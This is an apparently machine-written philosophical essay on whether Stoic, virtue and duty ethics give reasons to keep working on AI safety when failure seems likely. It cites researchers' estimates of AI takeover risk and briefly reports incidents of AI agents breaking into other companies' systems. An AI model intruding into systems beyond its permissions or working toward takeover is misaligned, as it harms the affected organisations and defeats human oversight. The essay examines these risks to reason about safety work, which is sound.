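# Stoic, virtue-based and duty-based reasons to work on AI safety when failure seems likely

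## Why expecting to fail raises a problem about reasons and motives

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, up to and including human extinction. Some people in the field think a catastrophe is more likely than not, but they keep working to prevent it. For them the work is a likely-lost cause, meaning an aim that someone pursues expecting to fail but without ruling out success.

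One argument for continuing with a cause that seems likely to fail is that even a small chance of preventing an enormous loss is reason enough to try. Older philosophical traditions offer reasons that don't depend on results. The Stoics of ancient Greece and Rome distinguished what is up to us from what is not, and held that a good life depends only on what is up to us. Other philosophers hold that brave or loyal action has worth whatever its results, or that a person can have a duty to try even when success is unlikely. People who work on AI safety have borrowed from all of these, often while saying that results are what they care about. This raises the question of whether the borrowed ideas support that concern for results or replace it with another aim without people noticing.

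### What researchers expected in late 2026

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the now standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. In November 2026 he opened the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto, by telling the audience that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he meant AI systems would be pursuing goals and running events on Earth, and that a person would have about as much chance of stopping them as of stopping the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible, and hoped that governments would lower it by slowing development down. A week later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* with the podcaster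 Dwarkesh Patel (2026), he put the risk for the next year alone nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers press on without precautions.

This was a change of mind for Christiano. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. He had also just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, in September, hoping to reduce the risk from there. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he wrote at the time that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the danger to an acceptable level.

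Evan Hubinger leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act in accordance with human goals and values) at the AI company Anthropic. In a September 2026 post quoted in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026), he gave a personal estimate of more than 10% that AI will kill all humans within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and was not clearly on track to find one. He considered the risk from existing models low.

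Neither man quite said that he expects to fail. A risk somewhat above 10% means humanity will probably survive the decade. Christiano's coin flip was about the chance of a takeover if nobody slows down, and a takeover need not kill everyone. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, come closer to saying so. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write that the expected outcome is human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. But they think a sufficiently aggressive policy response can still prevent extinction.

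The essay *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* is by a recent parent who thinks failure is very likely. The writer compares the situation to having a terminally ill relative with no known treatment, except that everyone is the patient. They estimate the chance that the arrival of superintelligence still goes well ("3% chance? 5%? Not sure") and conclude that a good person keeps trying.

Many experts think all this is badly mistaken. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He attributed that year's incidents of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems to leaky test environments and poor oversight, both preventable. The cognitive scientist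 Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, takes the present harms of AI seriously but rejects extinction by 2030 as fantasy.

The software engineer Jake Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that a percentage from a senior researcher sounds like an expert forecast, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no established field has a record of predicting one. One person's figures can also vary widely. The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2024, in a remark that Bensinger and colleagues quote, that he thought the existential risk was above 50%. In September 2026, according to Semafor, he called 10% a "not unreasonable" estimate of the risk of extinction. It is safest to read these numbers as reports of how worried a well-informed person is. These reports are enough to show that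 some people expect to fail, though whether they are right is a separate question.

### Results, character and duty

Three families of ethical theory bear on what she should do.

Consequentialism is the view that acts are right or wrong according to how good their results are, compared with the results of the alternatives. Because nobody knows the results in advance, consequentialists usually choose by expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving 50 people has an expected value of five lives, so by this measure it is better than saving four people for certain. For a strict consequentialist, a career that does some good is still the wrong choice if another career open to the same person would do more.

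Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle among others, starts from character. A virtue is a stable excellence, such as courage or justice, that shows in both a person's judgment and her actions. To decide what to do, one asks what a person with such a character would do in the same situation. Results still matter, because a just person cares what happens to others and a brave person does not sacrifice her life pointlessly. But an act can be fully admirable even if it achieves nothing.

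In duty-based ethics, of which Immanuel Kant's is the best-known version, some acts are required or forbidden for reasons other than their overall results. A lifeguard who swims out to a drowning child and arrives too late has done what she was required to do. Here, "duty" means a requirement to act that does not depend on whether the act succeeds.

Stoic, virtue-based and duty-based theories often recommend the same conduct because an act's likely results usually keep them in rough agreement. They diverge when an act will probably fail, because its likely results no longer clearly favour it.

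### A researcher who puts survival at 5%

Suppose that a researcher puts humanity's chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence at 5%. She believes that her whole career will raise that chance by one part in 100,000, from 5% to 5.001%. About 8 billion people are alive, and she assumes that the catastrophe would kill them all. Her expected contribution is then

8,000,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 80,000 lives.

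The sum leaves out future generations, and it is still far more than a doctor could hope to save in a lifetime of practice.

Her odds can be pictured as 100,000 possible futures, all equally likely as far as she can tell. In 94,999 of them, the catastrophe happens despite her work. In 5,000, humanity survives and would have survived without her. In the remaining one, her work prevents the catastrophe, and 8 billion people live who would otherwise have died. The figure of 80,000 lives saved is an average over that one success and the 99,999 futures in which her career makes no difference to whether anyone survives, so she doesn't save 80,000 people in any of them.

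So she can expect failure in two senses. She thinks her cause has about a 95% chance of failing, and her own work has a 99.999% chance of not deciding the outcome. These are easy to confuse, but the second has nothing to do with pessimism. A colleague who puts survival at 90% might give his own career the same one in 100,000 chance of deciding the outcome. His expected contribution would then also be 80,000 lives. Someone who votes in a national election is in a similar position.

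The two colleagues differ in what they can look forward to. He expects the field to succeed and to be able to say that he had a part in it, even if nobody can ever show that his part was needed. She expects the field to fail. The prospect of shared success keeps most people who work on large problems going, usually without their noticing. She has to work without that prospect, although the numerical case for her work is exactly as strong as the case for his.

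### Justification, motive and consolation

The example lets us separate three questions that a worried person tends to ask together: what makes it right to do this work, what motivates her to do it, and what makes it bearable if the work fails.

A justification is what makes an act right. The expected 80,000 lives could be one, and on a consequentialist view they are a strong candidate, provided that nothing else she could do has a higher expected value. Two things could weaken this justification. First, consequentialists disagree about whether an act's rightness depends on the results one could reasonably expect or on the actual results. If actual results are what count, her career will almost certainly turn out to have been a mistake, since in nearly every future she would have done more good as a nurse, if only by giving some patients a few better years. Second, the figure of one part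 in 100,000 is a guess. If the true figure is one in 100 million, the expected gain falls from 80,000 lives to 80, and many ordinary careers might compete with that. Gold's complaint about invented percentages therefore has more force here than against the bare claim that she is worried.

A person's motive for an act can differ from what justifies it. A surgeon may operate out of ambition, and that doesn't make the operation any less right. Someone may work devotedly at an AI company out of loyalty to friends there, on a project that makes matters worse. The danger for the researcher is that the justification moves her too little. She can check the expected-value calculation, find no error, and still be unable to start work on Monday, because the expected value comes from a success she never expects to see. Her motivation depends on what she believes and feels, even if her estimate is a poor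 forecast.

Consolation makes failure bearable, and it usually comes afterwards, as when members of a losing team tell each other that they played well. A catastrophe that kills everyone leaves nobody to console, so any comfort has to come beforehand, during the years in which a researcher expects to fail. Some people working on AI already need such comfort. Forlini cites a *Financial Times* report from September 2026 that some staff at Britain's AI Security Institute and at three leading AI companies had sought counselling, taken time off or spoken publicly of their distress because they feared their work could do serious harm.

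A view that answers one of these questions may not answer the others. Expected value bears on whether the work is justified, but many people find little comfort in it. Epictetus's advice to attend only to what is up to us looks mainly like a consolation, and it does not obviously favor AI safety over gardening. A duty to try might both justify the work and motivate someone to do it, but then torment her when she falls short. "Dignity points", which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2022 as a way of counting effort by its effect on humanity's odds of survival, look like an attempt to give pessimists a quantity they can still hope to increase. Whether a view is comforting is not evidence for or against it as an account of what is right.

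The three questions are hardest to keep apart when someone despairs. In *The Value of Climate Despair*, the philosophers Menges and Altehenger (2025) describe three aspects of despair, and their account carries over easily from climate change to AI safety. The despairing person thinks it very likely or certain that something terrible will happen or already has. She suffers severely, since on their view despair is never weak. Her motivation also shifts, often towards withdrawal. One of their examples is a woman on a Pacific atoll who expects the rising sea to drive her from her home.

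The researcher has the first aspect just by holding her beliefs, but that doesn't mean she must have the other two, or have them in full. Menges and Altehenger note that despair does not always end in inaction, and that someone who despairs of a future loss may still think she can do something to prevent it, while knowing that her chances are very low. The researcher is in this position. She would need consolation for the pain and a motive to counter the slackening, but neither the pain nor the slackening affects whether the work is justified.

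They also argue that despair can have value, because feeling it about a real and terrible prospect is a way of taking in how bad that prospect is. If they are right, a consolation that makes the prospect look better loses some of that value. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* makes a similar point in practical terms. It accepts two ways of changing a painful feeling, making one's beliefs truer or changing the world, and rejects comfort that depends on believing something false or looking away. That includes the comfort of telling oneself that there is still a chance, when the chance is 5% and one already knew it. The researcher therefore needs a motive that doesn't require her to change her 5% estimate without new evidence.

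The writer of the same essay also answers all three questions within a few pages. The justification is that although the chance of success is small, the future at stake is so large that the expected value is still enormous. A person who has lost $999,000 of a million in a fire does not burn the last thousand. For motive, the writer turns to virtue, asking how a good person lives in such times and answering that such a person does not give up and retire to the countryside. The consolation is the hope of being able to feel, at the end, that one lived virtuously. The writer notices this shift from expected value to virtue and explains that consequentialist calculation determines what counts as virtuous, but human minds handle virtues more easily than calculations. If so, talk of virtue is a convenient way to express concern for results. But a person can get the satisfaction of having lived well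 from work that adds nothing to the 5%.

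## The Stoic division between what is up to us and what is not

Stoicism began in Athens around 300 BC and was still taught in the Roman Empire four centuries later. The most quoted Stoic advice today comes from Epictetus, one of the school's late teachers. He spent part of his life as a slave in Rome, in the household of one of Nero's administrators, and taught philosophy there after gaining his freedom. When the emperor Domitian banned philosophers from Italy in 89 AD, Epictetus opened a school at Nicopolis in north-western Greece. He wrote nothing himself, but his pupil Arrian recorded his teaching in the *Discourses*, of which four books survive, and abridged it in a short *Handbook*. The advice opens the *Handbook*, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epictetus* warns that the abridgement can mislead readers about why he held his views.

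### What Epictetus puts on each side

The *Handbook of Epictetus* counts our opinions, impulses, desires and aversions as up to us, because they are our own doing. Our bodies, possessions, reputations and public offices are not up to us. Nobody can hinder or coerce a person who cares only about what is up to her. A person who treats the rest as her own will end up "thwarted, miserable, and upset".

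Epictetus gives the reasoning behind this list in the first chapter of the longer work, the *Discourses*. He argues that reason is the only human ability that can examine itself. Someone who knows grammar knows which words to use in a letter to a friend, but needs reason to decide whether to write at all. He concludes that the gods have put just one thing in our power, "the right use of appearances". An appearance, or impression, is anything that strikes the mind, from the sight of a dog to the thought that money is worth having. We can't help receiving impressions, but we can choose whether to accept them as true.

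Epictetus uses the word *prohairesis*, translated as choice, will or volition, for the part of the mind that accepts or refuses impressions. A. A. Long (2002) suggests in *Epictetus* that the philosopher needed a special word because the mind as a whole also receives impressions, which simply happen to us. *Prohairesis* covers only judging, wanting and deciding, and for Epictetus it is the real person. If a tyrant threatens to chain him, he answers that the tyrant may chain his leg, but not even Zeus can overpower his will. He holds that even a man who gives in to a threat of death is compelled by his own judgment that obeying is better than dying.

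This division leaves very little up to us. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists the success or failure of a person's projects among the "externals", the things outside her choice, along with her looks and relationships. For the researcher who puts humanity's chance of survival at 5%, both humanity's survival and the success of her own research are externals.

### Why desire should stay on one side

According to Epictetus, to desire something is to set out to get it, and anyone who fails to get what she desires is unfortunate. Things that are not up to us may fail to come, so anyone who desires health, public office or a long life for her children depends on luck for her happiness. Long explains that Epictetus understands happiness as the fulfilment of every reasonable desire, which rules out even the possibility of disappointment. A happy person can therefore desire only what nobody can withhold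 from her.

The conclusion is hard to accept. In Homer, Odysseus sits on a rock and weeps for his wife. Epictetus says that if Odysseus really wept, he was miserable, and that no excellent person is miserable. Long grants that grieving for an absent wife seems natural and reasonable, and admits he has no completely persuasive reply to this objection.

A better argument is Epictetus's claim that whoever can give or withhold what a person wants is her master. Dickinson College Commentaries' *What Is and Is Not in Our Control* gives the example of public office. A man who thinks office is a good will flatter the powerful to get it, and so sacrifice his integrity, which was up to him. Similarly, a safety researcher who badly wants to keep her job at a leading AI company may find she has stopped raising objections.

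A person can give up desire for externals and still act, so this Stoic teaching is not advice for a researcher to quit. The Dickinson commentary distinguishes desire, which aims at what a person takes to be good, from impulse, which aims at appropriate conduct towards other people. Epictetus tells beginners to suspend desire altogether for a while and to use impulse "with reservation", meaning that they aim at a result on the understanding that something may prevent it. The Stoics also held that some externals, such as health, are worth choosing although they are not goods, and they explained this by comparing a good life to archery. In *How magnanimity is consistent with care*, another chapter of the *Discourses*, Epictetus says that carelessness about externals is bad, because how we use them is up to us.

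But he would tell her that human extinction is not an evil. The same chapter imagines a passenger on a sinking ship who drowns without screaming or blaming God, because whatever comes into being must perish and he is a part of the whole "as an hour is a part of the day". Epictetus could say this calmly because he believed that a benevolent god governs the universe. Long insists that this theology is central to Epictetus's thought and that tranquillity follows from it.

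A person can be a Stoic without the theology. The psychotherapist Donald Robertson, in *A response to James Warren’s review in Polis, 26, 1, 2009*, points out that the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius thought virtue was the only true good whether the world came from a god or from colliding atoms. Since virtue is the only true good in both versions, neither treats extinction as bad, and a researcher who thinks the deaths of 8 billion people would be terrible has to reject this part of Stoicism. She can still follow Epictetus's advice about where to direct her attention, but she has to find her own grounds for it.

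### "Up to us" does not mean "open to our influence"

Most people now meet Epictetus's division as the "dichotomy of control", a label from the later literature, according to the U.S. Naval Academy's *Epictetus’s Discourses with Running Commentary Book I, Chapter 1*. In the popular version, we control some things and not others, and we should concentrate on the things we control. Living Stoicism's *What is Controlling What?* (2023) calls this a "naïve misinterpretation" and recommends Long's 2018 translation, which uses the phrase "what is up to us". Readers go wrong when they count too many things as up to us. The word "control" is only part of the problem, since the Dickinson commentary uses it throughout and still draws the line where Epictetus did.

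In *What Many People Misunderstand about the Stoic Dichotomy of Control*, Michael Tremblay translates the Greek phrase *eph' hēmin* as what depends on us, or has its cause in us. He rejects two common readings.

One reading, on which we control only what we can decide to change on the spot, is too narrow. A man with a bad temper can't just decide to be calm, and may need years of practice. His anger is still up to him in the Stoic sense, because his own character keeps him from being calm.

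The more popular reading of what is up to us is too broad. By Tremblay's test, something is not up to a person if anything outside her character, beliefs and choices could stop it, however much she influences it. A coach might tell her team that they can't control the referee, only how well they play. But Tremblay says that how well he plays a soccer match is not up to him either, since he might catch the flu, sprain an ankle or be hit by a car on the way to the game.

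The researcher has one chance in 100,000 of deciding whether humanity survives, and by this test whether she succeeds is no more up to her than the weather. Finishing next month's paper is not up to her either, because she could fall ill or her employer could cancel the project. Her judgment that the work is worth doing is up to her, and so is her decision to try.

Readers have questioned whether the line can be that sharp. In a comment on Tremblay's article, the physician Ronald Pies asks about pain after surgery. How much it hurts depends partly on the patient's attitude and partly on the injury and the drugs, so he thinks "up to us" should be a matter of degree. Tremblay separates the physical sensation, which has only external causes, from the patient's judgment that it is terrible, which also depends on the patient's character. Another commenter, Greg Lopez, defends the Stoic answer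 but admits that it assumes a small core of the mind that is free to accept or reject impressions and can be cleanly separated from everything else. Anyone who thinks exhaustion or depression can affect the act of judging will doubt this assumption, and people who have spent years expecting a catastrophe have some reason to doubt it.

### Irvine's third category

The philosopher William Irvine tried to make the scheme more practical in *A Guide to the Good Life* (2009), a popular introduction to Stoicism. He divides things into those we control completely, such as our goals and values, those we don't control at all, such as whether the sun rises, and those we control to some extent, such as whether we win a game of tennis. Most of what people care about is in the last group, where he advises replacing external goals with internal ones. In examples from *The Christian Century*'s review of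 the book, a tennis player should aim to be the best player she can be rather than to win a tournament, and an employee should aim to work as hard as possible rather than to get the boss's approval.

Robertson recommends the book to beginners but thinks its third category, things partly up to us, damages the theory. For the Stoics, only what is up to us can be good or bad. If things partly up to us could be partly good, part of a person's happiness would depend on fate, which is what Epictetus set out to prevent. Robertson also thinks the third category reduces to the other two. A tennis match is partly under a player's control because some parts of it are and others are not, so each part belongs to one of the original two groups. He adds that Irvine himself returns to two groups when he separates internal from external goals.

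Irvine's larger difference from the ancient Stoics is over what the division is for. They made virtue the goal of life, and tranquillity came with it, whereas Irvine makes tranquillity the goal. He says his version is unlike that of any particular ancient Stoic. Robertson objects that if tranquillity mattered above all, a lobotomy and a daily tranquilliser would be a reasonable way to get it.

Tremblay's soccer match raises another problem for internal goals. Being the best tennis player I can be takes years of health, coaching and free time, and I could lose any of these. By the strict test, this goal is also an external, and only trying is up to me.

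Irvine's advice is not Epictetus's, but the difference has an advantage for someone who cares about results. A consequentialist deciding where to direct her effort needs to know what she can influence and by how much. The ancient division doesn't help with this, because it puts one chance in 100,000 in the same class as no chance at all. Irvine's middle category contains the things that might be worth her effort. Internal goals might then make people try less hard, but that is a separate worry.

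### The division in arguments about AI

In December 2025 Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, wrote *You will be OK* (Barak, 2025), a post for young people frightened about AI. His advice was close to the popular version of Epictetus, though he did not mention the Stoics. He argued that if doom has some probability X that a person can do nothing about, she should focus on the remaining "1-X fraction of the probability space", which he described as the part she controls. He noted that a generation of Americans and Russians lived under a real risk of nuclear war and still went about their lives. Where people do have some say, as with traffic accidents, he advised taking sensible precautions and then putting the matter out of mind. He said that even people who work on lowering the risk from AI, as he does, should not spend all their time worrying about it,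 for the sake of their health and their work.

Barak's X covers the 94,999 of the researcher's 100,000 possible futures in which the catastrophe happens whatever she does. She does not control the other 5,001 either, since humanity survives without her help in all but one of them, but in all of them she has a later life to plan for. A pension, a degree or a healthy back will be useful to her in every one, so Barak's rule makes good sense for her private life, even with a 5% chance of survival. Her safety work decides whether humanity survives in just one future, so she has to choose her career by asking how much that future is worth, not which futures she controls.

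Several readers objected to the post. One noted that people avoid smoking although most smokers don't die of lung cancer. This reader thought a danger could be ignored only if its probability was well below 1%, though whether one can reasonably affect the danger was also a "big Q". Another, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said that an employee of an AI company was telling young people to cheer up about a future that his own industry might be destroying. On 1 January 2026 Barak added a note explaining that he had meant to offer a prediction that AI will most likely improve life enormously for most people, and a working hypothesis for daily life. He was not encouraging complacency, and he did not want readers to excuse governments or companies, "including my own", from their responsibilities.

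An earlier dispute was also about who is entitled to the advice. In early 2024 Roon, the pseudonym of a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that little needed to change for AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most tasks) to arrive. He told his readers that "Worrying about timelines is idle anxiety, outside your control", and that they would do better to worry about whether their parents hated them. He said AGI would still happen if half of his colleagues died, so if he felt no control, nobody else should.

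The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of the replies. One critic, Simeon, claimed that fewer than 200 irreplaceable people worked at the forefront and that any one of them could affect the pace. Tolga Bilge agreed with Roon that if OpenAI stopped, a less responsible company would take its place, and concluded that governments had to act.

Mowshowitz agreed with Roon that anxiety about AGI is idle for most people, who neither have influence nor are trying to get any. He thought Roon went wrong in concluding that all such anxiety is idle because nobody can affect the outcome. Roon partly agreed. He told Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture and had attacked him at length, that Leahy was "obviously not powerless" and should do what he could for his cause. Roon also said he had raised his own worries about releases with OpenAI's leadership. These concessions left little of the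 claim that nobody had any control, and the remaining disagreement was mainly about how much people like Roon could do.

### When everyone can say "not up to me"

Suppose that a dangerous project needs at least 600 of a company's 1,000 engineers. Each engineer correctly believes that nearly all the others will stay. If she alone resigns, the project goes ahead with the remaining 999, so she can truthfully say that the outcome does not depend on her. All 1,000 can say the same, although 401 resignations would stop the project. Bilge's remark about OpenAI describes the same situation with companies in place of engineers. Advice to ignore what one can't control would reassure these engineers, who are jointly causing the danger, even though the same advice looks harmless when given to a frightened student.

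The objection is strong against the popular reading, on which people should stop attending to outcomes they have little influence over, but weaker against Epictetus. On his test, no outcome is up to anyone. Whether a shooter kills his target is not up to him, since the gun may jam, but nobody thinks this excuses his decision to fire. If an engineer says that the catastrophe is not up to her, the same is true of her chief executive, and it has no bearing on whether either of them acts well. The engineer's decision to contribute is always up to her.

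In a smaller case, a company is about to publish a new way of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and one of its safety researchers thinks publication would help attackers more than defenders. She does not have the last word, but whether to object is up to her, even if she is likely to lose the argument.

Epictetus's example is Helvidius Priscus, a Roman senator. The emperor Vespasian ordered him to stay away from the senate, and then to attend in silence. Helvidius answered that as long as he was a member he had to go, and that if asked for his opinion he had to say what he thought right. When Vespasian threatened him with death, Helvidius said, "You will do your part, and I will do mine." Someone asks Epictetus what good Helvidius did, being only one man. Epictetus replies that he stood out and set an example for the rest, as the purple stripe does for a toga. In the company of 1,000,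 setting an example could have practical effects, because a first resignation may make the next 400 more likely.

The Stoic reply still leaves open what a person's part is. In the *Handbook*, a student worries that his country will go without help if he stays out of politics, and Epictetus tells him that it is enough if each person fulfils his own task. In the passage about the voyage, the traveller chooses the captain, the crew and the day of sailing. When the storm comes, his part is done, and the rest is the captain's business. An engineer could easily use the same reasoning to say that her task is to write good code and that any disaster is management's concern. Roon came close to this when he described his spirituality as "find your duty and do it without fretting about the outcome", and added that he had found his. Leahy replied that such a morality "can justify anything, depending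 on what 'duty' you pick".

Epictetus has a partial defence. He says that a foot on its own should stay clean, but a foot that belongs to a body must sometimes step in the mud. A human being likewise belongs to a community that includes all others, so a job description can't settle what her part is. But he uses the image mainly to reconcile people to illness, danger and early death, and an engineer could not use it to decide whether to resign. Alex Richardson, in *The Stoic’s Lacuna*, finds an ethical gap at the centre of Stoicism, and suggests that the philosophy appealed to people in an empire too vast for most civic action to affect. Helvidius shows that a Stoic need not be passive. But his sense of what a senator owed to Rome came from outside the division, and an engineer would likewise need some view of what is just before the division could guide her.

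### Heroic responsibility

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named the opposite attitude "heroic responsibility" in his online novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (2010–2015). His Harry tells Hermione it means that whatever happens is always one's own fault. On this view, someone who reports a problem to a teacher remains responsible for it and has also failed if the teacher doesn't fix it, even if they followed the rules or did their best.

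This can't be right as an account of who causes what, because it would make each of the 1,000 engineers wholly to blame for what they do together, and each critic wholly to blame for not stopping them. It works better as a habit of asking what else one could do. A safety researcher who sends her manager a memo and then feels her part is done has stopped early, and the voyage passage gives her a respectable reason for stopping. Someone with Harry's attitude would find out whether the manager had read the memo and, if necessary, go to the manager's manager.

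A Stoic could do all this as well, since the decision to keep looking for options is up to her. The two attitudes differ once she has no options left. Epictetus would say that a researcher who has judged and chosen well has nothing to reproach herself with, even if everyone dies, whereas by Harry's standard she has failed. If she puts the chance of survival at 5%, then by her own estimate she has a 95% chance of failing by that standard, however well she works.

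## The Stoic archer: why aiming well is enough

Harry and Epictetus would reach opposite judgments of a researcher who did everything she could and still lost. Epictetus's judgment needs explaining, because we normally say that a person who tried to get something and didn't has failed. The Stoics thought she should work in earnest for health, safety and the survival of other people, but that her life would be no worse if she achieved none of them. To hold both views, they separated two kinds of value.

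### Good things and preferred things

One of the best surviving accounts of this is the third book of Cicero's *De Finibus* (*On Ends*), a dialogue from 45 BC. Cicero was not a Stoic himself, so he has the Stoic Roman senator Cato the Younger explain it.

Cato's central claim is that virtue is the only good. He argues that whatever is good deserves praise, and whatever deserves praise is morally honourable, so whatever is good is morally honourable. This will not persuade anyone who thinks good eyesight is good, since nobody deserves praise for having it. The ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius gives a better argument, in a passage that lecture notes for the University of Vermont's *CLAS 196/PHIL 196* cover. He says that a good thing always benefits its owner, but people can use health and wealth badly, so neither is a good. A torturer's strong arms make him a worse man, for example, whereas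 nobody can use justice to do wrong. Someone could still reply that health is a good that bad people misuse.

The Stoics held that only virtue is good, but Zeno, who founded the school, still assigned different values to "indifferents", the things that are neither good nor bad. Health, sound senses, freedom from pain and wealth have positive value, their opposites have negative value, and some things have neither. He drew these distinctions because, as Cato argues, wisdom would have no use if there were never a reason to choose one thing over another. Aristo, another early Stoic, rejected them and held that it doesn't matter whether one is healthy or sick. Zeno called the indifferents with positive value "promoted" or "preferred", borrowing the word from royal courts, where people speak of promoting a courtier but never the king. Preferred indifferents, which include humanity's survival,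 are worth choosing, but they are not goods and nobody needs them for a good life.

Cato insists that this is a difference in kind. No amount of health adds up to a good. He compares the good to honey, which is sweet because of its own flavour and not by comparison with other foods. A Stoic therefore can't put her own honesty and 80,000 lives into one expected-value calculation. But Cato allows that preferred things differ in degree, so she can compare them with one another and may prefer a plan that saves more people.

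The Stoics also had a separate word for pursuing such things, saying that a wise person desires virtue but "selects" health. Brennan (2000), in *Reservation in Stoic Ethics*, explains that to select dinner is to judge, correctly, that dinner is a preferred indifferent that one should go and get. Someone who selects dinner still shops and cooks, but doesn't judge that dinner is a good. That judgment would be a mistake, and the Stoics thought that emotions such as greed and fear consist of mistakes of this kind.

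### The archer

In the second century BC, two heads of the Stoic school included selection in their definitions of the goal of life. Diogenes of Babylon said the goal was to reason well in selecting natural things, such as health. According to the University of Vermont notes, his successor, Antipater of Tarsus, said it was to do everything in one's power, "continually and without deviation", to get the things that nature promotes.

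Cato illustrates the idea with a man who shoots an arrow or throws a spear at a target. The man has to do everything he can to shoot straight, and doing so corresponds to the ultimate goal in life. *The Metaphor of the Stoic Archer, Explained* (Burton, 2022) quotes a translation in which hitting the target is "to be selected but not sought". A gust of wind may carry the arrow wide after it leaves the bow, but that can't change how well he shot.

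Suppose the researcher chooses the project most likely to reduce the danger, checks her results, publishes the unwelcome ones and warns the people who could act on them. She has then fully reached the goal that Antipater describes, even if everyone dies anyway. Careless work would fall short of that goal even if one of her mistakes happened to save the world. The words "everything" and "without deviation" make the formula demanding, since they rule out writing an easy paper that will please her manager and change nothing. A person can't use the formula to excuse half-hearted work by saying that results were never up to her.

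Aristotle had already made a similar point about doctors. As Klein (2014) explains in *Of Archery and Virtue*, Aristotle distinguished the job of medicine, which is to promote health as far as possible, from its end, which is health itself. A doctor can therefore treat an incurable patient properly. But Aristotle still thought health was a good and that the doctor should want it. On Klein's reading, a Stoic doctor does everything in her power to cure the patient without desiring the cure, because desiring it would mean falsely believing that it is good.

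### If the target isn't good, why aim at it?

Carneades, who led Plato's Academy in the second century BC, was the sharpest ancient critic of this view. In 155 BC he defended justice before the Roman senate and attacked it the next day. Cato the Elder, the great-grandfather of Cicero's Stoic speaker, was so alarmed that he had Carneades sent back to Athens.

Carneades argued that no skill is concerned only with itself. Medicine deals with health and navigation with sailing a ship, so a skill of living must also deal with something outside itself, which gives the skill its point. If he is right, the Stoics have two options. They can count things like health as part of the good life, as Aristotle did, and give up the claim that virtue is enough for it. Or they can admit that there are two ultimate goals, virtue and the things that virtue tries to get.

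About two centuries later, Plutarch made fun of the archer example in the *Moralia*. He wrote that anyone who said an archer does everything he can for the sake of doing so, and not in order to hit the target, would seem to be talking in riddles. He also suspected that the Stoic argument was circular. The Stoics say that the goal is to select wisely, and that wise selection picks things that have value. But if those things have value only because selecting them helps us reach the goal, the Stoics haven't explained why we should select them.

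The Stoics replied that some skills have no product. Cato says wisdom is more like acting or dancing, where the performance is the goal, than like medicine or navigation. Klein thinks the archer passage is part of the same reply. Most scholars read it as a straightforward comparison of virtue to archery, but Klein points out that ordinary archers want to hit the target, while this archer's only goal is to aim well. He thinks the Stoics' real model was a game. Chrysippus, the third head of the school, used the example of playing catch, and Epictetus said that Socrates at his trial was like a man playing ball, with prison, exile and poison as the ball. Players have to care about playing well, though nobody thinks the ball itself matters.

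Klein borrows a modern version of the point from the philosopher Thomas Hurka. Getting a golf ball into a hole from 220 yards in one stroke may be a fine achievement, even though it isn't especially valuable for the ball to be there. A golfer can therefore sensibly aim at something she doesn't think valuable in itself, so Plutarch was wrong to suggest that the Stoic archer makes no sense.

But games are a poor model for rescuing people. The position of a golf hole is arbitrary, and the game would be just as good with the hole ten yards to the left. If the survival of humanity were an arbitrary target too, a game in which the players tried to bring about extinction could be just as good. The Stoics would reject this, because they think that nature itself recommends life and health. But then life and health are worth having independently of any game. Cicero makes this complaint in his own voice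 in the fourth book of *De Finibus*, where he says that the Stoics admit natural things are worth choosing for their own sakes but refuse to count them as part of the chief good.

Sellars's *Stoicism and the Art of Archery* shows how far the performance model can go by comparing the Stoic archer with the Japanese master who taught archery to the German philosopher Eugen Herrigel. The master told Herrigel to put the thought of hitting right out of his mind and said that one could be a master without hitting every time. This attitude is reasonable for someone who practises archery as a spiritual exercise, but not for a lifeguard, because other people's lives depend on the result.

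I think Carneades is right about what is good, but the Stoics are right about how to judge a person's performance. A surgeon operates because the patient's life matters, but her skill and care determine how well she operates. If the patient dies after a faultless operation, we don't conclude that she operated badly, and she has no reason to either. Our researcher can accept this without pretending that survival isn't good. She then has a standard she can meet even if the other 95% happens. She still has a reason to grieve if it does, which the Stoics had hoped to remove.

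### Aiming at a result "if nothing prevents it"

To limit disappointment, the Stoics attached a condition to their plans in advance. Seneca, a Roman Stoic of the first century AD, says that a wise man begins everything with the reservation "if nothing intervenes to impede". He will sail if nothing happens to stop him. He will go to dinner in freezing weather because he promised, but not if it snows.

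Marcus Aurelius applies the idea to dealings with other people. He tells himself to try persuasion first, and to act even against their wishes when justice requires it. If someone stops him by force, he should accept it calmly, use the obstacle to practise a different virtue, and remember that his impulse came with a reservation. A researcher whose employer cancels her project could use the cancellation to practise patience, or frankness about why it was a mistake.

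Scholars disagree about what a reservation is. Brad Inwood, in *Reason and Human Action in Early Stoicism* (1985), treated it as part of what the person wants. On this account, a Stoic wants to be healthy unless Zeus has planned otherwise. Either she will be healthy or Zeus will have planned otherwise, so she gets what she wants whatever happens.

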